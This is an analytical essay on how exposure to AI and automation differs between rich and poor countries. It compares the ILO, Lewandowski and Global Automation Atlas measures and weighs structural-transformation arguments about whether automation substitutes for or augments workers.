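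Lewandowski and colleagues also look for characteristics that go with higher exposure. The most important is ICT intensity, the share of workers in the same country and sector who use computers. In their main calculation, it accounts for 41 percent of the variation between countries, compared with 19 percent for the mix of occupations and 17 percent for human capital, which includes education and tested literacy. When they measure development by an index of human capital instead of income per person, ICT intensity accounts for 24 percent, less than education and skills together. The ranking of the two therefore depends on a fairly arbitrary choice of how to measure development. The researchers don't treat any of these figures as causal effects.

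The most exposed jobs are concentrated in high-income countries, which have 26 percent of the employment in the data but 59 percent of the most exposed quarter of jobs. Low- and lower-middle-income countries have 40 percent of employment but 17 percent of the most exposed quarter.

### Inferring tasks from computer use

The ILO study by Gmyrek and colleagues reaches a similar conclusion with a different index and a different method of comparing the two surveys, STEP and PIAAC. Caunedo, Keller and Shin (2023) devised that method in *Technology and the Task Content of Jobs across the Development Spectrum* because they did not trust a direct comparison of the answers. People tend to answer a yes-or-no question differently from one with a scale, and many STEP answers are missing. The non-response rate for questions about reading at work is 63 percent in Ghana and 56 percent in Sri Lanka.

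Both surveys do ask about computer use at work in the same words and with the same possible answers, and almost everyone responds. Caunedo and colleagues therefore use the PIAAC countries to estimate how computer use relates to other tasks. For reading, the equation is

READ(o, c) = α + β × COMP(o, c) + error,

where COMP is computer use in occupation o in country c. They put STEP's figures for computer use into the equation and take the result as the reading score for the STEP country. They do the same for six more types of task, including creative thinking, coaching others and controlling machines. They then combine the seven scores into broader groups. Reading and creative thinking, for example, make up "non-routine analytical" work.

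Caunedo and colleagues find that workers in richer countries do more analytical and interpersonal work and less routine work. When income per person is 2.7 times as high (one unit on a logarithmic scale), the analytical score is higher by 0.46 of the standard deviation across American occupations. Differences in tasks within occupations account for 0.28 of that, and differences in the mix of occupations account for 0.19. Tasks again matter more than the mix of occupations, but their share of the difference is about 60 percent, compared with the earlier figure of 78 percent.

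Gmyrek and colleagues apply the method to 46 countries, 31 from PIAAC and 15 from STEP. Seven of these, all in Europe except Chile, have data on detailed occupations. Tasks vary with exposure in much the same way in all seven, although Chilean workers do more interpersonal work at every level of exposure. Fixed scores may therefore be adequate for comparing countries such as Belgium and Poland.

The differences between income groups are larger. In high-income countries, analytical work becomes more common from the ILO's Gradient 1 to Gradient 3. In middle-income countries, it is less common at all three gradients and hardly increases across them. The published comparison has no separate low-income group.

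To adjust the exposure scores, Gmyrek and colleagues fit a curve to the data from all 46 countries,

exposure(o) = f₁(computer use) + f₂(routine manual) + f₃(analytical) + f₄(interpersonal) + error,

and replace each occupation's original score with the value that the curve predicts from its tasks in each country. Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka drop markedly in the ranking, Japan and Singapore move up, and average exposure follows national income more closely than before. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that fixed scores probably overstate exposure in poorer countries.

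### How much of the result comes from the method

The ILO analysis calculates every task score in the STEP countries from computer use, so the four inputs to its curve all contain the same information for an occupation in Ghana. If the reading score were 2 + 0.5 × computer use, with computer use on a scale from 0 to 4, two workers in Accra who never use a computer would both score 2, even if one is an accountant who reads contracts and tax rules on paper all day and the other is a night guard who reads nothing. The finding that people in these countries do less analytical work therefore mostly reflects lower computer use.

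Caunedo and colleagues anticipated this objection and ran several checks. Their results stay similar when they estimate a separate equation for each occupation, and when they let the link between computers and tasks vary with national income. But both checks still depend on PIAAC countries. The poorest of these in their sample, Ecuador, had 20 percent of US income per person, while Ghana had 8 percent. More reassuringly, the predicted scores correlate strongly with scores built directly from STEP answers, although for reading in Ghana those answers come from a minority of the people surveyed.

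Lewandowski and colleagues avoid part of the problem by using STEP workers' answers about many different tasks. Even so, email use helps to predict 31 of their 35 abilities in the PIAAC version of the measure, and other questions cover spreadsheets and programming. An exposure score built partly from digital tasks will be higher where more people use computers, so some of the 41 percent they attribute to ICT intensity comes from how they built the score.

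Both studies also assume that a pattern found between occupations holds within each of them. American accountants send more emails than American bricklayers, and their jobs require more written comprehension. If an accountant in Ghana never uses email, the equation moves her score towards the bricklayer's, even though she may need to understand written rules as well as an accountant in Singapore does. The adjusted scores are therefore a better guide to how digital a job is than to how much thinking it involves. They are still useful for studying generative AI, which can more easily take on work that is already on a screen.

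*Explaining Differences in Routine and Nonroutine Work* (2019), an earlier study of 47 countries that Lewandowski co-wrote, offers a partial check because it builds its task measures directly from the survey answers. It finds that high-skill jobs are less routine in richer countries but finds no such pattern for middle- and low-skill jobs. This makes the difference between the two accountants more credible. It gives much less reason to lower the estimated exposure of shop assistants and drivers, who make up a large part of exposed employment in poor countries.

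STEP interviewed only people in cities, so all three of the main studies leave out farmers in every country to keep the comparison fair. The 78 percent figure therefore applies only to non-farm work. Job mix would almost certainly explain more of the gap if farmers were included, because farming is the biggest difference in job mix between poor and rich countries. A survey of cities also probably overstates how digital non-farm jobs are in the country as a whole, because it misses workers such as village teachers and rural clinic staff.

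The STEP data are also old, with most interviews from 2012 to 2014 and the latest from 2015 and 2016. Tasks can change a lot in that time. Lewandowski and colleagues find that average exposure rose in 12 of 13 high-income countries between the 2010s and early 2020s, mainly because tasks changed within occupations. Gmyrek and colleagues use the most recent PIAAC round for each country, so they compare some rich countries in 2022 or 2023 with poorer ones about a decade earlier. They acknowledge that timing and survey design explain part of the gap. If offices in Accra have gone digital since 2013, the adjustment now lowers Ghana's score too much.

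The adjustment is probably in the right direction for professional jobs, since the studies agree on this despite using different measures, but its size is much less certain. Exposure might also differ if AI does the same task better in one country than in the other, but none of the studies tests this.

### What the adjustment means for substitution

Lower exposure in poorer countries does not show whether AI would mostly replace or assist the workers who remain exposed. The ILO sorts jobs into gradients using both the mean and the spread of their task scores, but the adjustment produces only one predicted score for each broad occupation in each country. Gmyrek and colleagues therefore leave jobs in their original gradients and suggest that studies of individual countries re-sort them using local task data.

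Much could depend on that missing step. In a hypothetical country with 100 workers, a task adjustment cuts the number of exposed jobs from 20 to 12.

| Change in exposed jobs | Leaning to substitution | Leaning to augmentation | Substitution share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the adjustment | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| Only augmentation jobs drop out | 5 | 7 | 42% |
| Both groups shrink in proportion | 3 | 9 | 25% |
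| All substitution jobs and three augmentation jobs drop out | 0 | 12 | 0% |
| Eight augmentation jobs drop out and two others switch to substitution | 7 | 5 | 58% |

Total exposure is the same in the last four rows, but the substitution share ranges from zero to more than half. In the bottom row, even the number of substitution-leaning jobs rises. This could happen if accountants in a poor country do little analysis and spend most of their time recording transactions. Their work would then resemble a bookkeeping clerk's, and AI might replace more of it.

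Fixed scores probably overstate total exposure in many lower-middle-income countries. They probably also overstate the level of substitution, because total exposure is lower, but nobody has calculated by how much. Substitution's share of total exposure could be higher or lower than the scores show.

Some evidence suggests that accounting for these task differences would raise the ILO's substitution share in poorer countries. Clerks, whom the ILO mostly places in the substitution group, stay highly exposed at every income level, while professionals are less exposed in poorer countries. Gmyrek and colleagues also describe non-routine analytical tasks as the main targets for augmentation, and these tasks seem scarcer in poorer countries. If augmentation-leaning jobs lose the most exposure, the ILO's result would move closer to that of Garg and colleagues, who find a higher substitution share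 in poor countries. But many finance and computing professionals are also in the ILO's substitution group, and lower exposure among them would reduce the share. Lewandowski and colleagues cannot settle the question because the index they adapt does not separate substitution from augmentation.

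## The same task can be automatable in one country and not in another

Even if an accountant in Ghana and one in Singapore did the same tasks, technology might be able to do more of them in Singapore. Payroll software, for example, needs staff records it can read, a bank that accepts electronic payments and a reliable power supply. A country-conditioned measure therefore scores the same task separately under each country's infrastructure, capital and institutions.

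The main example is the Global Automation Atlas by Garg and colleagues, which covers 124 economies that together account for about 99 percent of the world's people and output. Unlike a fixed-score measure, it uses the same list of tasks everywhere but lets the scores vary by country.

### How a language model labels the tasks

Garg and colleagues shorten each of their 18,797 O*NET task statements to a title of five to ten words. They pair every title with every country and send the pairs, one at a time, to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a low-cost language model from Google. This produces about 2.33 million sets of labels. The model receives only general instructions, the title and the country's name, so any information it uses about local conditions, such as those in offices in Chad, comes from its training.

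The instructions ask about ordinary workplaces around 2026 and technology that is already on the market. Leading firms, isolated pilots and systems that need special support from a donor or vendor do not count. The model first identifies the core of the task, meaning its essential output or the part that takes the most time. It then assigns four labels:

1. Technology channel: the mechanism through which technology would do the core of the task.
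2. Exposure: a level from 0 to 3, with levels 2 and 3 counting as exposed.
3. Labour margin: substitution, augmentation, or either one if neither clearly dominates in typical use in that country.
4. Role of AI: whether the technology depends on a component that has learned from data. If it would do the task in much the same way without one, AI is not central.

The model also writes a rationale of up to 35 words. The table lists the five channels. Its last column gives AI's role in each, taken from the May 2026 version of the study by Garg and colleagues.

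| Channel | What the technology does | Example | AI central (% of exposed tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based workflow | Follows fixed steps | Payroll | 34 |
| Physical execution | Moves or shapes objects | Warehouse picking | 33 |
| Information transformation | Drafts, translates or extracts content | Transcription | 98 |
| Planning and control | Chooses schedules, routes or settings | Dispatching vehicles | 84 |
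| Inference and scoring | Predicts or classifies | Spotting defects | 98 |

The labour margin applies only to exposed tasks, so a task counts as augmentation only if the technology also reduces the labour required for the core of the task. The augmentation category is narrow because tasks that a tool merely helps with stay at level 1.

### A school report in China and in Chad

One of the American tasks is preparing the reports on students and activities that a school's administration requires. Garg and colleagues print the model's rationales for China and Chad. According to the rationale for China, software can combine each student's data and draft an account of their performance, which the teacher then checks and refines. The rationale for Chad is that records are scattered and mostly kept by hand, so software can offer only simple assistance.

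The task is therefore exposed in China but not in Chad. The printed example includes only this result and the rationales, but the labelling rules suggest what the other labels would be.

| Label | China | Chad |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Exposed, probably level 2 | Not exposed, probably level 1 |
| Technology channel | Probably information transformation | None, or a tool that only assists |
| Labour margin | Probably either one | None, because the task is not exposed |
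| Role of AI | Probably central | Makes no difference to the exposed total |

If schools in Chad moved their records into a database, the task's label could change without any progress in AI. The same applies to checking who owns a piece of land. Garg and colleagues give this as an example of work that technology can do more easily where registries and verification rules are formal than where the answer depends on a broker or someone who knows the local office.

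Other tasks get the same result almost everywhere. Ordinary business software can work out the costs for a bill, so that task is automatable in both Saudi Arabia and Burundi. Treating a wound takes dexterity and clinical judgement, so it can't be automated in Greece or Somalia. The invoice clerk's main work is therefore exposed even in very poor countries, and some of the nurse's work isn't exposed in any country, including rich ones.

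In low-income countries, 43.2 percent of all the tasks studied are exposed under American conditions but not under local ones, compared with 6.7 percent in high-income countries. The ranking of occupations by exposure also differs more from the American one in low-income countries, where the correlation is typically 0.76, than in high-income countries, where it is typically 0.95. But most of the country effect is a general rise or fall in exposure across occupations. Differences between occupations account for 48.8 percent of the variation in exposure, differences between countries for 43.9 percent, and particular occupations being unusually exposed or unexposed in particular countries for only 7.3 percent.

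### Exposure and substitution by income group

The share of tasks exposed to automation ranges from 3.3 percent in South Sudan to 61.6 percent in China. The table below averages the regional figures in the study's supplement, giving each country equal weight. Its last column multiplies the exposed share by the substitution share. Some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Income group | Countries | Exposed (% of tasks) | Substitution share | Either one | Augmentation share | Level of substitution (% of tasks) |
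|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 15 | 45% | 48% | 5% | 7 |
| Lower-middle | 35 | 33 | 36% | 56% | 8% | 12 |
| Upper-middle | 27 | 48 | 36% | 54% | 10% | 17 |
| High | 41 | 56 | 37% | 53% | 10% | 21 |

The level of substitution is three times as high in rich countries as in low-income ones. Substitution's share of exposed work, however, is eight points higher in low-income countries than in high-income ones, and almost identical across the three higher income groups. The Atlas therefore supports the claim that exposed work leans more towards substitution in Mali or Uganda than in Poland, but offers little support for the same claim about lower-middle-income countries as a group.

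Substitution exceeds augmentation in every country, by almost four to one on average in high-income countries and about eight to one in low-income ones. This is partly because the augmentation category is narrow.

The higher substitution share in low-income countries probably comes from which tasks are exposed there. In the poorest countries, these are mostly tasks that simple software can finish by itself. Clerks are not easier to replace there. For billing and posting clerks, 78 percent of exposed tasks lean towards substitution in low-income countries, compared with 86 percent in high-income ones. For bank tellers, the figures are 81 and 86 percent. Between low-income and lower-middle-income conditions, about a fifth of the unexposed tasks become exposed, with around 15 percent of the unexposed tasks moving into the "either one" category, 5 percent into substitution and 1 percent into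 augmentation. Nearly all the tasks that already leaned towards substitution stay there, so substitution grows as a share of all work but shrinks as a share of exposed work.

Exposure varies widely among middle-income countries. China, an upper-middle-income country, has the highest exposure of all. Average exposure in lower-middle-income countries is 48 percent in the Middle East and North Africa but 27 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. Garg and colleagues find that income and internet use are the best predictors of exposure. The substitution share tends to be lower where regulation is better and workers have more capital. It tends to be higher where informality is more common, but this link reverses after adjusting for income.

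AI could either replace or assist workers in roughly 45 to 55 percent of exposed tasks, a share large enough to cancel the difference between rich and poor countries. If firms used AI to replace people in half of these tasks in low-income countries and in 62 percent of them in high-income countries, about 69 percent of exposed work would end in substitution in both groups. Such a difference is plausible because employers have more reason to replace people where wages are high.

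### Much exposed work in poor countries does not need AI

Rule-based workflow makes up more than half of exposed tasks in low-income countries, about 40 percent in lower-middle-income countries and about a quarter in high-income countries. Physical execution makes up only about 5 percent of exposed tasks in low-income countries but 25 percent in high-income countries, probably because robots need capital and large, orderly workplaces.

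AI is central to about 35 percent of exposed tasks in the poorest countries and more than 70 percent in the richest. As a share of all tasks, the figures are 6 percent in low-income countries and 43 percent in high-income ones. For billing clerks, AI is central to only 10 percent of exposed tasks in low-income countries but 65 percent in high-income ones. Ordinary accounting software could take over much of a billing clerk's job in Burundi, so a study of AI alone might miss that automation.

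Even with ordinary software left out, Garg and colleagues report that AI-based exposure is still mostly substitution in low- and middle-income countries, and that augmentation is concentrated in a smaller group of mostly high-income economies. AI seems less substitution-heavy than fixed-rule software. In the May version, they find that countries where AI is central to more of the exposed work tend to have lower substitution shares. They also find that the split between substitution and augmentation within each channel is similar across income groups, so a good part of the difference between rich and poor countries probably comes from the mix of channels.

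These results depend on how exposure is defined. Global Automation Atlas' *Key Findings*, an undated page on the project's website, reports that exposed tasks in many countries lean more towards AI that supports workers than AI that replaces them, the opposite of the October result. The page appears to come from an earlier release. It covers only AI and defines exposure by what is technically possible, whether or not the technology is cheap and reliable enough to reduce labour.

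### What the validation tests cover

The exposure labels agree fairly well with other measures of exposure. Their correlation with GPT-4's ratings of exposure to language models is 0.54 across 18,739 tasks, and 0.75 for the 98 tasks that people rated. Across 23 European countries, manufacturers use more industrial robots where the Atlas shows more exposure to physical automation, with a correlation of 0.69.

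Testing whether the country adds useful information is harder. Garg and colleagues use a World Bank survey of the technologies that firms use in 12 countries, including Burkina Faso and Ethiopia. They predict how advanced firms' technology is in each country from data on the other 11. Country-specific scores reduce the prediction error by 12.6 percent compared with fixed scores, which are the same for every country, and they do better in 11 of the 12 countries. But the fixed scores contain no information about the country, so adding income per person to them might have reduced the error just as much. Once the researchers remove the average differences between countries, industries and business functions, the country-specific scores explain less than 0.1 percent of the remaining variation in technology.

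Eurostat's data on firms that use AI are a harder test of the country-specific scores, because the baseline already includes an index of each country's readiness for AI. Adding the scores still reduces the prediction error by about 8 percent and improves the predictions for 19 of 23 countries. All of these countries are European, so the result is weak evidence about Mali or Uganda.

The most informative test uses records of what people in 95 countries do with Anthropic's model Claude. After accounting for each country's overall level of use and each activity's worldwide popularity, Garg and colleagues check whether an activity takes up more of a country's Claude use where the Atlas gives it a higher score. It does, but the association is tiny for detailed tasks. When a task's score is one standard deviation higher, its share of use is only 0.02 standard deviations higher. The figure rises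 to 0.19 when they group the tasks into 34 broad activities. The Atlas therefore seems to contain some information about particular kinds of work in particular countries, but not much about single tasks.

The evidence for the labour margin is much weaker. When the researchers gave the same tasks to an OpenAI model without naming a country, its answers matched Gemini's on whether a task was exposed in 75.1 percent of cases. For exposed tasks, the two models' labels for the labour margin matched in only 48.5 percent of cases, while random choices among three labels would match about a third of the time. The one comparison with actual use relies on Anthropic's sorting of Claude conversations into those that automate work and those that augment it. The automated share is higher where the Atlas finds more substitution, but this result is only just statistically significant, and it becomes imprecise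 when activities that people use Claude for more often get more weight. None of the tests measures whether firms that adopted the technology went on to employ fewer people.

The two models differ systematically in how they rate tasks, so their disagreements do not largely cancel out over thousands of tasks, as random errors would. The OpenAI model puts more tasks in the middle levels, and Garg and colleagues note in the May version that its threshold for exposure is somewhat lower. In low-income countries only 15 percent of tasks are above the threshold, so a small change in the threshold could considerably change the mix of tasks above it. An eight-point gap in the substitution share is not large compared with this uncertainty.

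### Stereotypes, American tasks and equal weights

A language model with little information about work in Chad might label tasks there from a general picture of poor countries, with paper records and unreliable power. The labels follow development closely. A few standard indicators, such as income, schooling and internet use, explain about 93 percent of the variation between countries in average exposure and 92 percent in the substitution share, but only 11 and 19 percent within income groups. Real differences in development could produce this pattern, but so could labels based on a country's reputation.

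Some of the model's rationales are more convincing than others. One is that Burundi lacks large-scale electronic securities trading, which can be checked. The rationales for reading the news on air are weaker. In Côte d'Ivoire, the rationale is that text-to-speech is a credible replacement, while in South Sudan it is based on human presence, language and local credibility. Credibility presumably matters to listeners in Côte d'Ivoire too, so it doesn't explain why the two countries differ.

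Most of the validation tests cannot rule out stereotypes, because a stereotype that is right on average would also improve predictions. The Claude test avoids this problem by removing each country's overall level, but its effects are small. Stereotypes could affect the substitution share as well as total exposure. If the model rates tasks as if an office in a poor country had only basic accounting software, the exposed tasks will be those that such software can complete. The ranking of countries by exposure is therefore more credible than the differences in their labour margins. The rule against donor-supported systems may also lower scores in poor countries, where donors pay for some of the software in clinics and schools.

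Another weakness of the Atlas is that it uses an American task list without adjusting for the differences in tasks that Lewandowski and colleagues find between countries. The job profile *Title Examiners, Abstractors, and Searchers*, for instance, includes checking whether unpaid taxes restrict the use of a property and copying recorded mortgages and deeds. Where few plots have written titles, someone buying land might instead ask the neighbours and a village elder. The Atlas can label the American task as unexposed there, but it does not measure the work people do instead. Garg and colleagues acknowledge this problem, especially for informal work.

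The Atlas also gives every task equal weight. The example below is an invented low-income country with 100 workers. It uses the Atlas's average exposure for each occupation in low-income countries.

| Occupation | Workers | Exposed share of tasks | Contribution to national exposure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market farmers | 60 | 8% | 4.8 |
| Sales workers | 20 | 22% | 4.4 |
| Building trades | 10 | 4% | 0.4 |
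| Teachers | 5 | 11% | 0.6 |
| General office clerks | 5 | 56% | 2.8 |

Weighted total exposure is 13 percent, close to the unweighted average of 15 percent. But farmers and sales workers now account for about 70 percent of it, so the country's substitution share depends mostly on how technology would change farming and selling. Garg and colleagues reweight total exposure by employment for 91 countries and find that richer countries still have more of it, although reweighting changes the results noticeably for some countries. They also use employment data to compare women and men, and find that the level of substitution is about 1.8 percentage points higher for women, almost entirely because of the occupations they work in. Neither analysis shows whether low-income countries would still have a higher substitution share after reweighting.

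### Why the Atlas and the ILO disagree

The substitution share is lower for poorer countries in the ILO's scores but higher for low-income countries in the Atlas, partly because the two cover different technologies. Gmyrek and colleagues study only generative AI, while nearly two-thirds of the exposed tasks in the poorest countries of the Atlas do not need AI. The ILO's index puts drivers on the augmentation side. In the Atlas, which includes machines that can steer, 30 percent of heavy-truck drivers' tasks lean towards substitution and only 1 percent towards augmentation, on average across countries. But this difference in coverage cannot be the whole explanation, since AI-based exposure in poorer countries also leans towards substitution in the Atlas.

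The two studies also differ in that the ILO counts workers and the Atlas counts tasks. If software could completely take over three of a shop assistant's ten tasks but do nothing for the other seven, the ILO would probably classify the job as augmentation, because its task scores vary so much. The Atlas would record three substitution tasks and no augmentation. The ILO would then count every shop assistant under its label, while the Atlas would count each task once.

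The Atlas puts half of the exposed work in an "either one" category, which makes its substitution share smaller but does not explain the different order. If all of that work counted as augmentation, substitution would still make up 45 percent of exposed work in low-income countries and 37 percent in high-income ones. The treatment of level 1 tasks, which technology only assists, could matter more. They make up 24 percent of all task–country pairs, compared with 15 percent for substitution and 4 percent for augmentation. The ILO's augmentation group probably includes many of them, because it contains jobs with fairly low average scores.

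If the Atlas counted level 1 tasks as exposed and as augmentation, augmentation would rise from 4 to 28 percent of all pairs, well above substitution. If level 1 made up 24 percent of tasks in every income group, the substitution share would be about 17 percent in low-income countries and 26 percent in high-income ones, the same order the ILO finds. The true level 1 share may vary by income, but if it is 24 percent in high-income countries, anything above about 11 percent in low-income countries would reverse the Atlas's result. The disagreement may therefore depend largely on whether modest help from technology counts as augmentation.

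The last difference is that the Atlas labels tasks separately for each country, based on local conditions. Every country has the same tasks with the same weights, so all the differences between countries in the Atlas's main figures come from these labels. In the ILO's main figures, they come from the mix of jobs. The two findings can therefore both be true. Even in low-income countries, more than half of a billing clerk's tasks lean towards substitution, but few people there have clerical jobs.

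## The structural-transformation argument, premise by premise

A country's exposure to AI depends on what work its people do, which changes as the country grows richer. Economists' theories of this change suggest why AI might replace workers in a larger share of the exposed work in poor countries than in rich ones. But the theories supply only part of that argument, and the rest depends on conflicting exposure data.

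### Rising incomes

A family that can barely feed itself spends much of its extra money on food. Once it eats well, it spends more on clothes and furniture, and later on school fees, doctors and restaurant meals. Economists measure this with the income elasticity of demand, which here means the percentage rise in purchases when total spending grows by 1 percent and prices stay the same. Goods with an elasticity above one take up a growing share of the budget.

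*Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2021) estimates these elasticities for 39 countries since the Second World War. The table compares a poor and a rich country from the sample in 2000.

| Country | Agriculture | Manufacturing | Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | 0.57 | 1.15 | 1.29 |
| Netherlands | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.04 |

In their model, the elasticity for sector i is

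η_i = σ + (1 − σ) × ε_i / ε̄.

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people switch to goods that become relatively cheaper. Each sector has a fixed parameter ε_i, lowest for agriculture and highest for services, and ε̄ is their average weighted by spending. As people spend more on services, ε̄ rises and the income elasticities fall. This is why manufactured goods are a mild luxury in Tanzania but a necessity in the Netherlands, even though both countries have the same parameters in the model.

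Household surveys support that assumption. Indian families in Comin and colleagues' data spend 52 percent of their budgets on food and American families 12 percent, yet the relative sizes of the estimated parameters are very similar in the two countries. When the researchers divide the economy more finely, agriculture and mining have the lowest income elasticities, and finance, insurance and real estate have the highest, so growth creates demand for office work in particular.

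### Unequal productivity growth

Workers would also change sectors if every good had the same income elasticity. Suppose farmers learn to grow twice as much per person. If people don't want twice as much food, the country needs fewer farmers. Ngai and Pissarides (2007), in *Structural change in a multi-sector model of growth*, isolate this effect by setting all income elasticities to one. For two sectors i and j that make only consumer goods, they show that

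growth rate of (n_i / n_j) = (1 − σ) × (γ_j − γ_i),

where n is a sector's share of employment and γ is the growth rate of its productivity. If σ is below one, the goods are poor substitutes, and workers move towards the sector where productivity grows more slowly. If σ is exactly one, employment shares stay the same, and above one workers move towards the faster-growing sector. The formula does not apply to manufacturing, which also makes machines, so its employment depends partly on how much the country invests.

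Suppose a country has 60 farm workers, 30 service workers and 10 factory workers. Comin and colleagues calibrate their model to American data with σ = 0.5 and productivity growth of 2.9 percent a year in agriculture and 1.1 percent in services. With these values, the country's ratio of service workers to farm workers grows by 0.5 × (2.9 − 1.1) = 0.9 percent a year.

Their model adds an income effect of (1 − σ) × (ε_i − ε_j) × the growth rate of real consumption. With their ε values of 1.20 for services and 0.05 for agriculture, and consumption growth of 2 percent a year, the effect is 0.5 × 1.15 × 2 = 1.15 percent a year. The table shows the result after 50 years if the number of factory workers stays at 10.

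| Force | Farm workers | Service workers |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 30 |
| Unequal productivity growth only | 50 | 40 |
| Rising income only | 48 | 42 |
| Both | 38 | 52 |

The productivity effect is probably weaker in poor countries than this example suggests. In the World Bank working paper *Generative AI*, Liu (2024) reports that output per worker in high-income countries grew by an average of more than 4 percent a year in agriculture and about 1.5 percent in services between 1950 and 2010. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, it grew by only 1.5 percent a year in agriculture and 0.4 percent in low-skill services such as shops and restaurants. The gap between the sectors is less than half as large in these countries, so it moves fewer workers.

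Economists disagree about whether income or relative prices matter more. Comin and colleagues attribute to income at least 73 percent of the shifts their model predicts within countries. One of their reasons is that quantities and spending mostly move together in the data. Price changes alone would move them in opposite directions, because when a good with poor substitutes becomes relatively cheaper, people buy relatively more of it but spend a smaller share of their money on it. Ngai and Pissarides cite older evidence that quantities change much less than spending, which favours the price explanation. The 73 percent figure is also less secure for services than for agriculture, because the variation the model predicts is 57 percent as large as the actual variation for services and 97 percent as large for agriculture.

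This disagreement matters for AI because the two forces could have opposite effects on office employment. Higher incomes would raise demand for accounting and software, while faster productivity growth in those services would mean fewer workers are needed for the same output. Liu's model of AI includes both.

### Trade

Trade loosens the link between what people in a country buy and what they produce, because the country can import food or machines instead of making them. Liu notes that smaller developing countries usually have to accept world prices. If such a country's farms become more productive, it can export the extra crops without lowering their price much, so it may keep its workers in farming or even add more. In the formula, demand for its crops behaves as if σ were well above one.

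Foreign competition can also keep a country out of a sector. Our World in Data's *Are emerging economies deindustrializing too quickly?* (2017) links the low share of factory jobs in many developing countries partly to the concentration of manufacturing in places such as China. It also cites factories' increased need for skilled workers, which makes it harder for farmers to move straight into factory jobs.

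### Where people work in each income group

Together, these forces produce large differences in employment. The table summarises Liu's data, which end in 2010. High-skill services here means finance, information technology and professional services such as law and engineering.

| Income group | Agriculture | Manufacturing | High-skill services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and lower-middle | More than half of jobs in most countries | Very low and flat | Very low and flat |
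| Upper-middle | Falling, and overtaken by low-skill services | Peaked at around 20% | Rising in some countries, but far below rich ones |
| High | Below 3% in most countries | Peaked at around 30%, then fell | Levelled off at about 20% in some countries |

More recent figures show the same contrast. Voronoi's *Services is the Top Employment Sector*, which charts World Bank data for 2023, shows three-quarters of workers in rich countries in services and 3 percent in agriculture, while most people in low-income countries farm. IndexMundi's *Low income* gives ILO estimates that agriculture fell from 66 percent of employment in low-income countries in 1991 to 57 percent in 2019. At that pace, agriculture's share would take about another 20 years to fall below half.

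Food also supports many jobs outside farming. IICA's *Employment in the agri-food sector* (2024) puts the wider agrifood sector at 64 percent of employment in low-income countries, 39 percent in middle-income countries and 11 percent in high-income ones.

By contrast, health care makes up 20 percent of employment in high-income countries but 5 to 6 percent in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, according to the World Bank's *Development Data on Jobs*.

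Some figures for the poorest countries are estimates that the ILO models where national data are missing. The ILO warns, in notes reproduced by Our World in Data, against using these estimates to compare countries. The group averages are more reliable, and the difference between 57 and 3 percent is too large to be produced by the modelling.

### The five premises

The argument for a falling substitution share combines these theories with the evidence on exposure:

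1. Income determines which sectors and occupations people work in.
2. In poor economies, the small exposed part of employment is mostly clerical, transactional and rule-based.
3. Such work is easy to codify, meaning to write down as explicit steps, and therefore easy to hand to a machine.
4. Professional, managerial and care work, which grows later, keeps human judgement and responsibility.
5. So the substitution share falls with development, while total exposure rises.

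Premise 1 and the claim in premise 4 that professional and care work grows later come mainly from the development literature. Premise 3 comes from research on automation, much of it about computers in rich countries. Premise 2 and the rest of premise 4 are inferences from exposure data. The conclusion is therefore an inference too, and no theory of structural transformation predicts it without those extra assumptions.

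Garg and colleagues come closest to making the whole argument. They describe automation in poor countries as rule-based and largely replacing workers, and they find that in professional, analytical and care work it leans more towards assisting them.

### Premise 1: income and the mix of jobs

Income is a good guide to how many people farm. In every country with Our World in Data figures, growth has moved workers out of agriculture and into services. Employment in industry rises and then falls as income grows, and the pattern is roughly the same whether we compare rich and poor countries in a single year or follow one country over time. This is useful because most exposure studies compare countries in only one year.

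Income is less useful for predicting where people work after they leave farming. South Africa in 2007 had about the same income per person as Italy in 1960, but almost twice the share of workers in services. Industry employed more than 40 percent of workers at its peak in Belgium, France, Germany, Sweden and Britain, a level that only Mauritius and Taiwan have matched outside Europe. In Comin and colleagues' model, changes in income and prices within countries account for 61 percent of the predicted variation in services relative to manufacturing. The rest involves lasting differences between countries that the model takes as given.

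The step from sectors to occupations is weaker still. Official statistics count a bookkeeper at a steel mill as a manufacturing worker and a cleaner at a bank as a finance worker. Exposure depends mostly on the occupation, so two countries with equally large service sectors can have very different exposure if one has more programmers and the other more street vendors. Even a correct forecast of occupations would miss the differences in tasks that Lewandowski and colleagues found between accountants' jobs in poor and rich countries.

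The process also seems to be slowing. According to a summary by Drishti IAS, an Indian exam-preparation company, the ILO found in 2026 that the pace at which workers move between sectors has halved worldwide over the past two decades. eTrade for all reports that the ILO sees this slowdown as a major obstacle to better jobs and higher productivity. Countries may therefore keep their current mix of jobs for longer than past experience suggests.

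### Premise 2: clerks, sellers and drivers

Whether exposed work in poor countries is mostly clerical depends on what one counts. Garg and colleagues count tasks, and their findings fit the premise well. Rule-based work makes up more than half of the exposed tasks in low-income countries. Clerical occupations are exposed even in these countries, while business, computing and other professional occupations become more exposed as income rises.

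By number of workers, however, the jobs that premise 2 describes make up only roughly a fifth of exposed employment in developing countries under the ILO's scores, or less if some jobs in the substitution group are professional ones. Few people in poor countries work in offices, and many sell things or drive, which the scores place in the augmentation group.

*AI's Economic Impact*, a chapter of the World Bank's 2026 report, gives the examples of Egypt, Ghana and Indonesia, where many workers have moved from farming into low-productivity services such as wholesale and retail. These countries tend to specialise in export-related jobs that AI can augment and is less likely to replace.

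Premises 2 and 3 can be combined only if "transactional" means the same thing in both. Calling a shop assistant's work transactional because she handles payments all day would help defend premise 2, but it would make premise 3 less plausible, since software can record a sale but can't unload a delivery or keep an eye on the stall. The meaning that makes premise 3 convincing leaves out most sellers.

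Clerical jobs are also more common in rich countries than in poor ones. They could still make up a smaller share of exposed work in rich countries, but only if professional and other exposed jobs increase even faster as national income rises.

### Premise 3: codified work

A machine can often do a task once someone has turned it into explicit steps and standard records. Garg and colleagues look for this pattern in their language model's short explanations of its labels. The model tends to label supplier payments and customs paperwork as exposed where invoices, approvals and tariff codes are in a standard form. It treats staff rosters similarly. Once a manager has recorded who is available and how many people each shift needs, software can replace much of the work of drawing up the roster.

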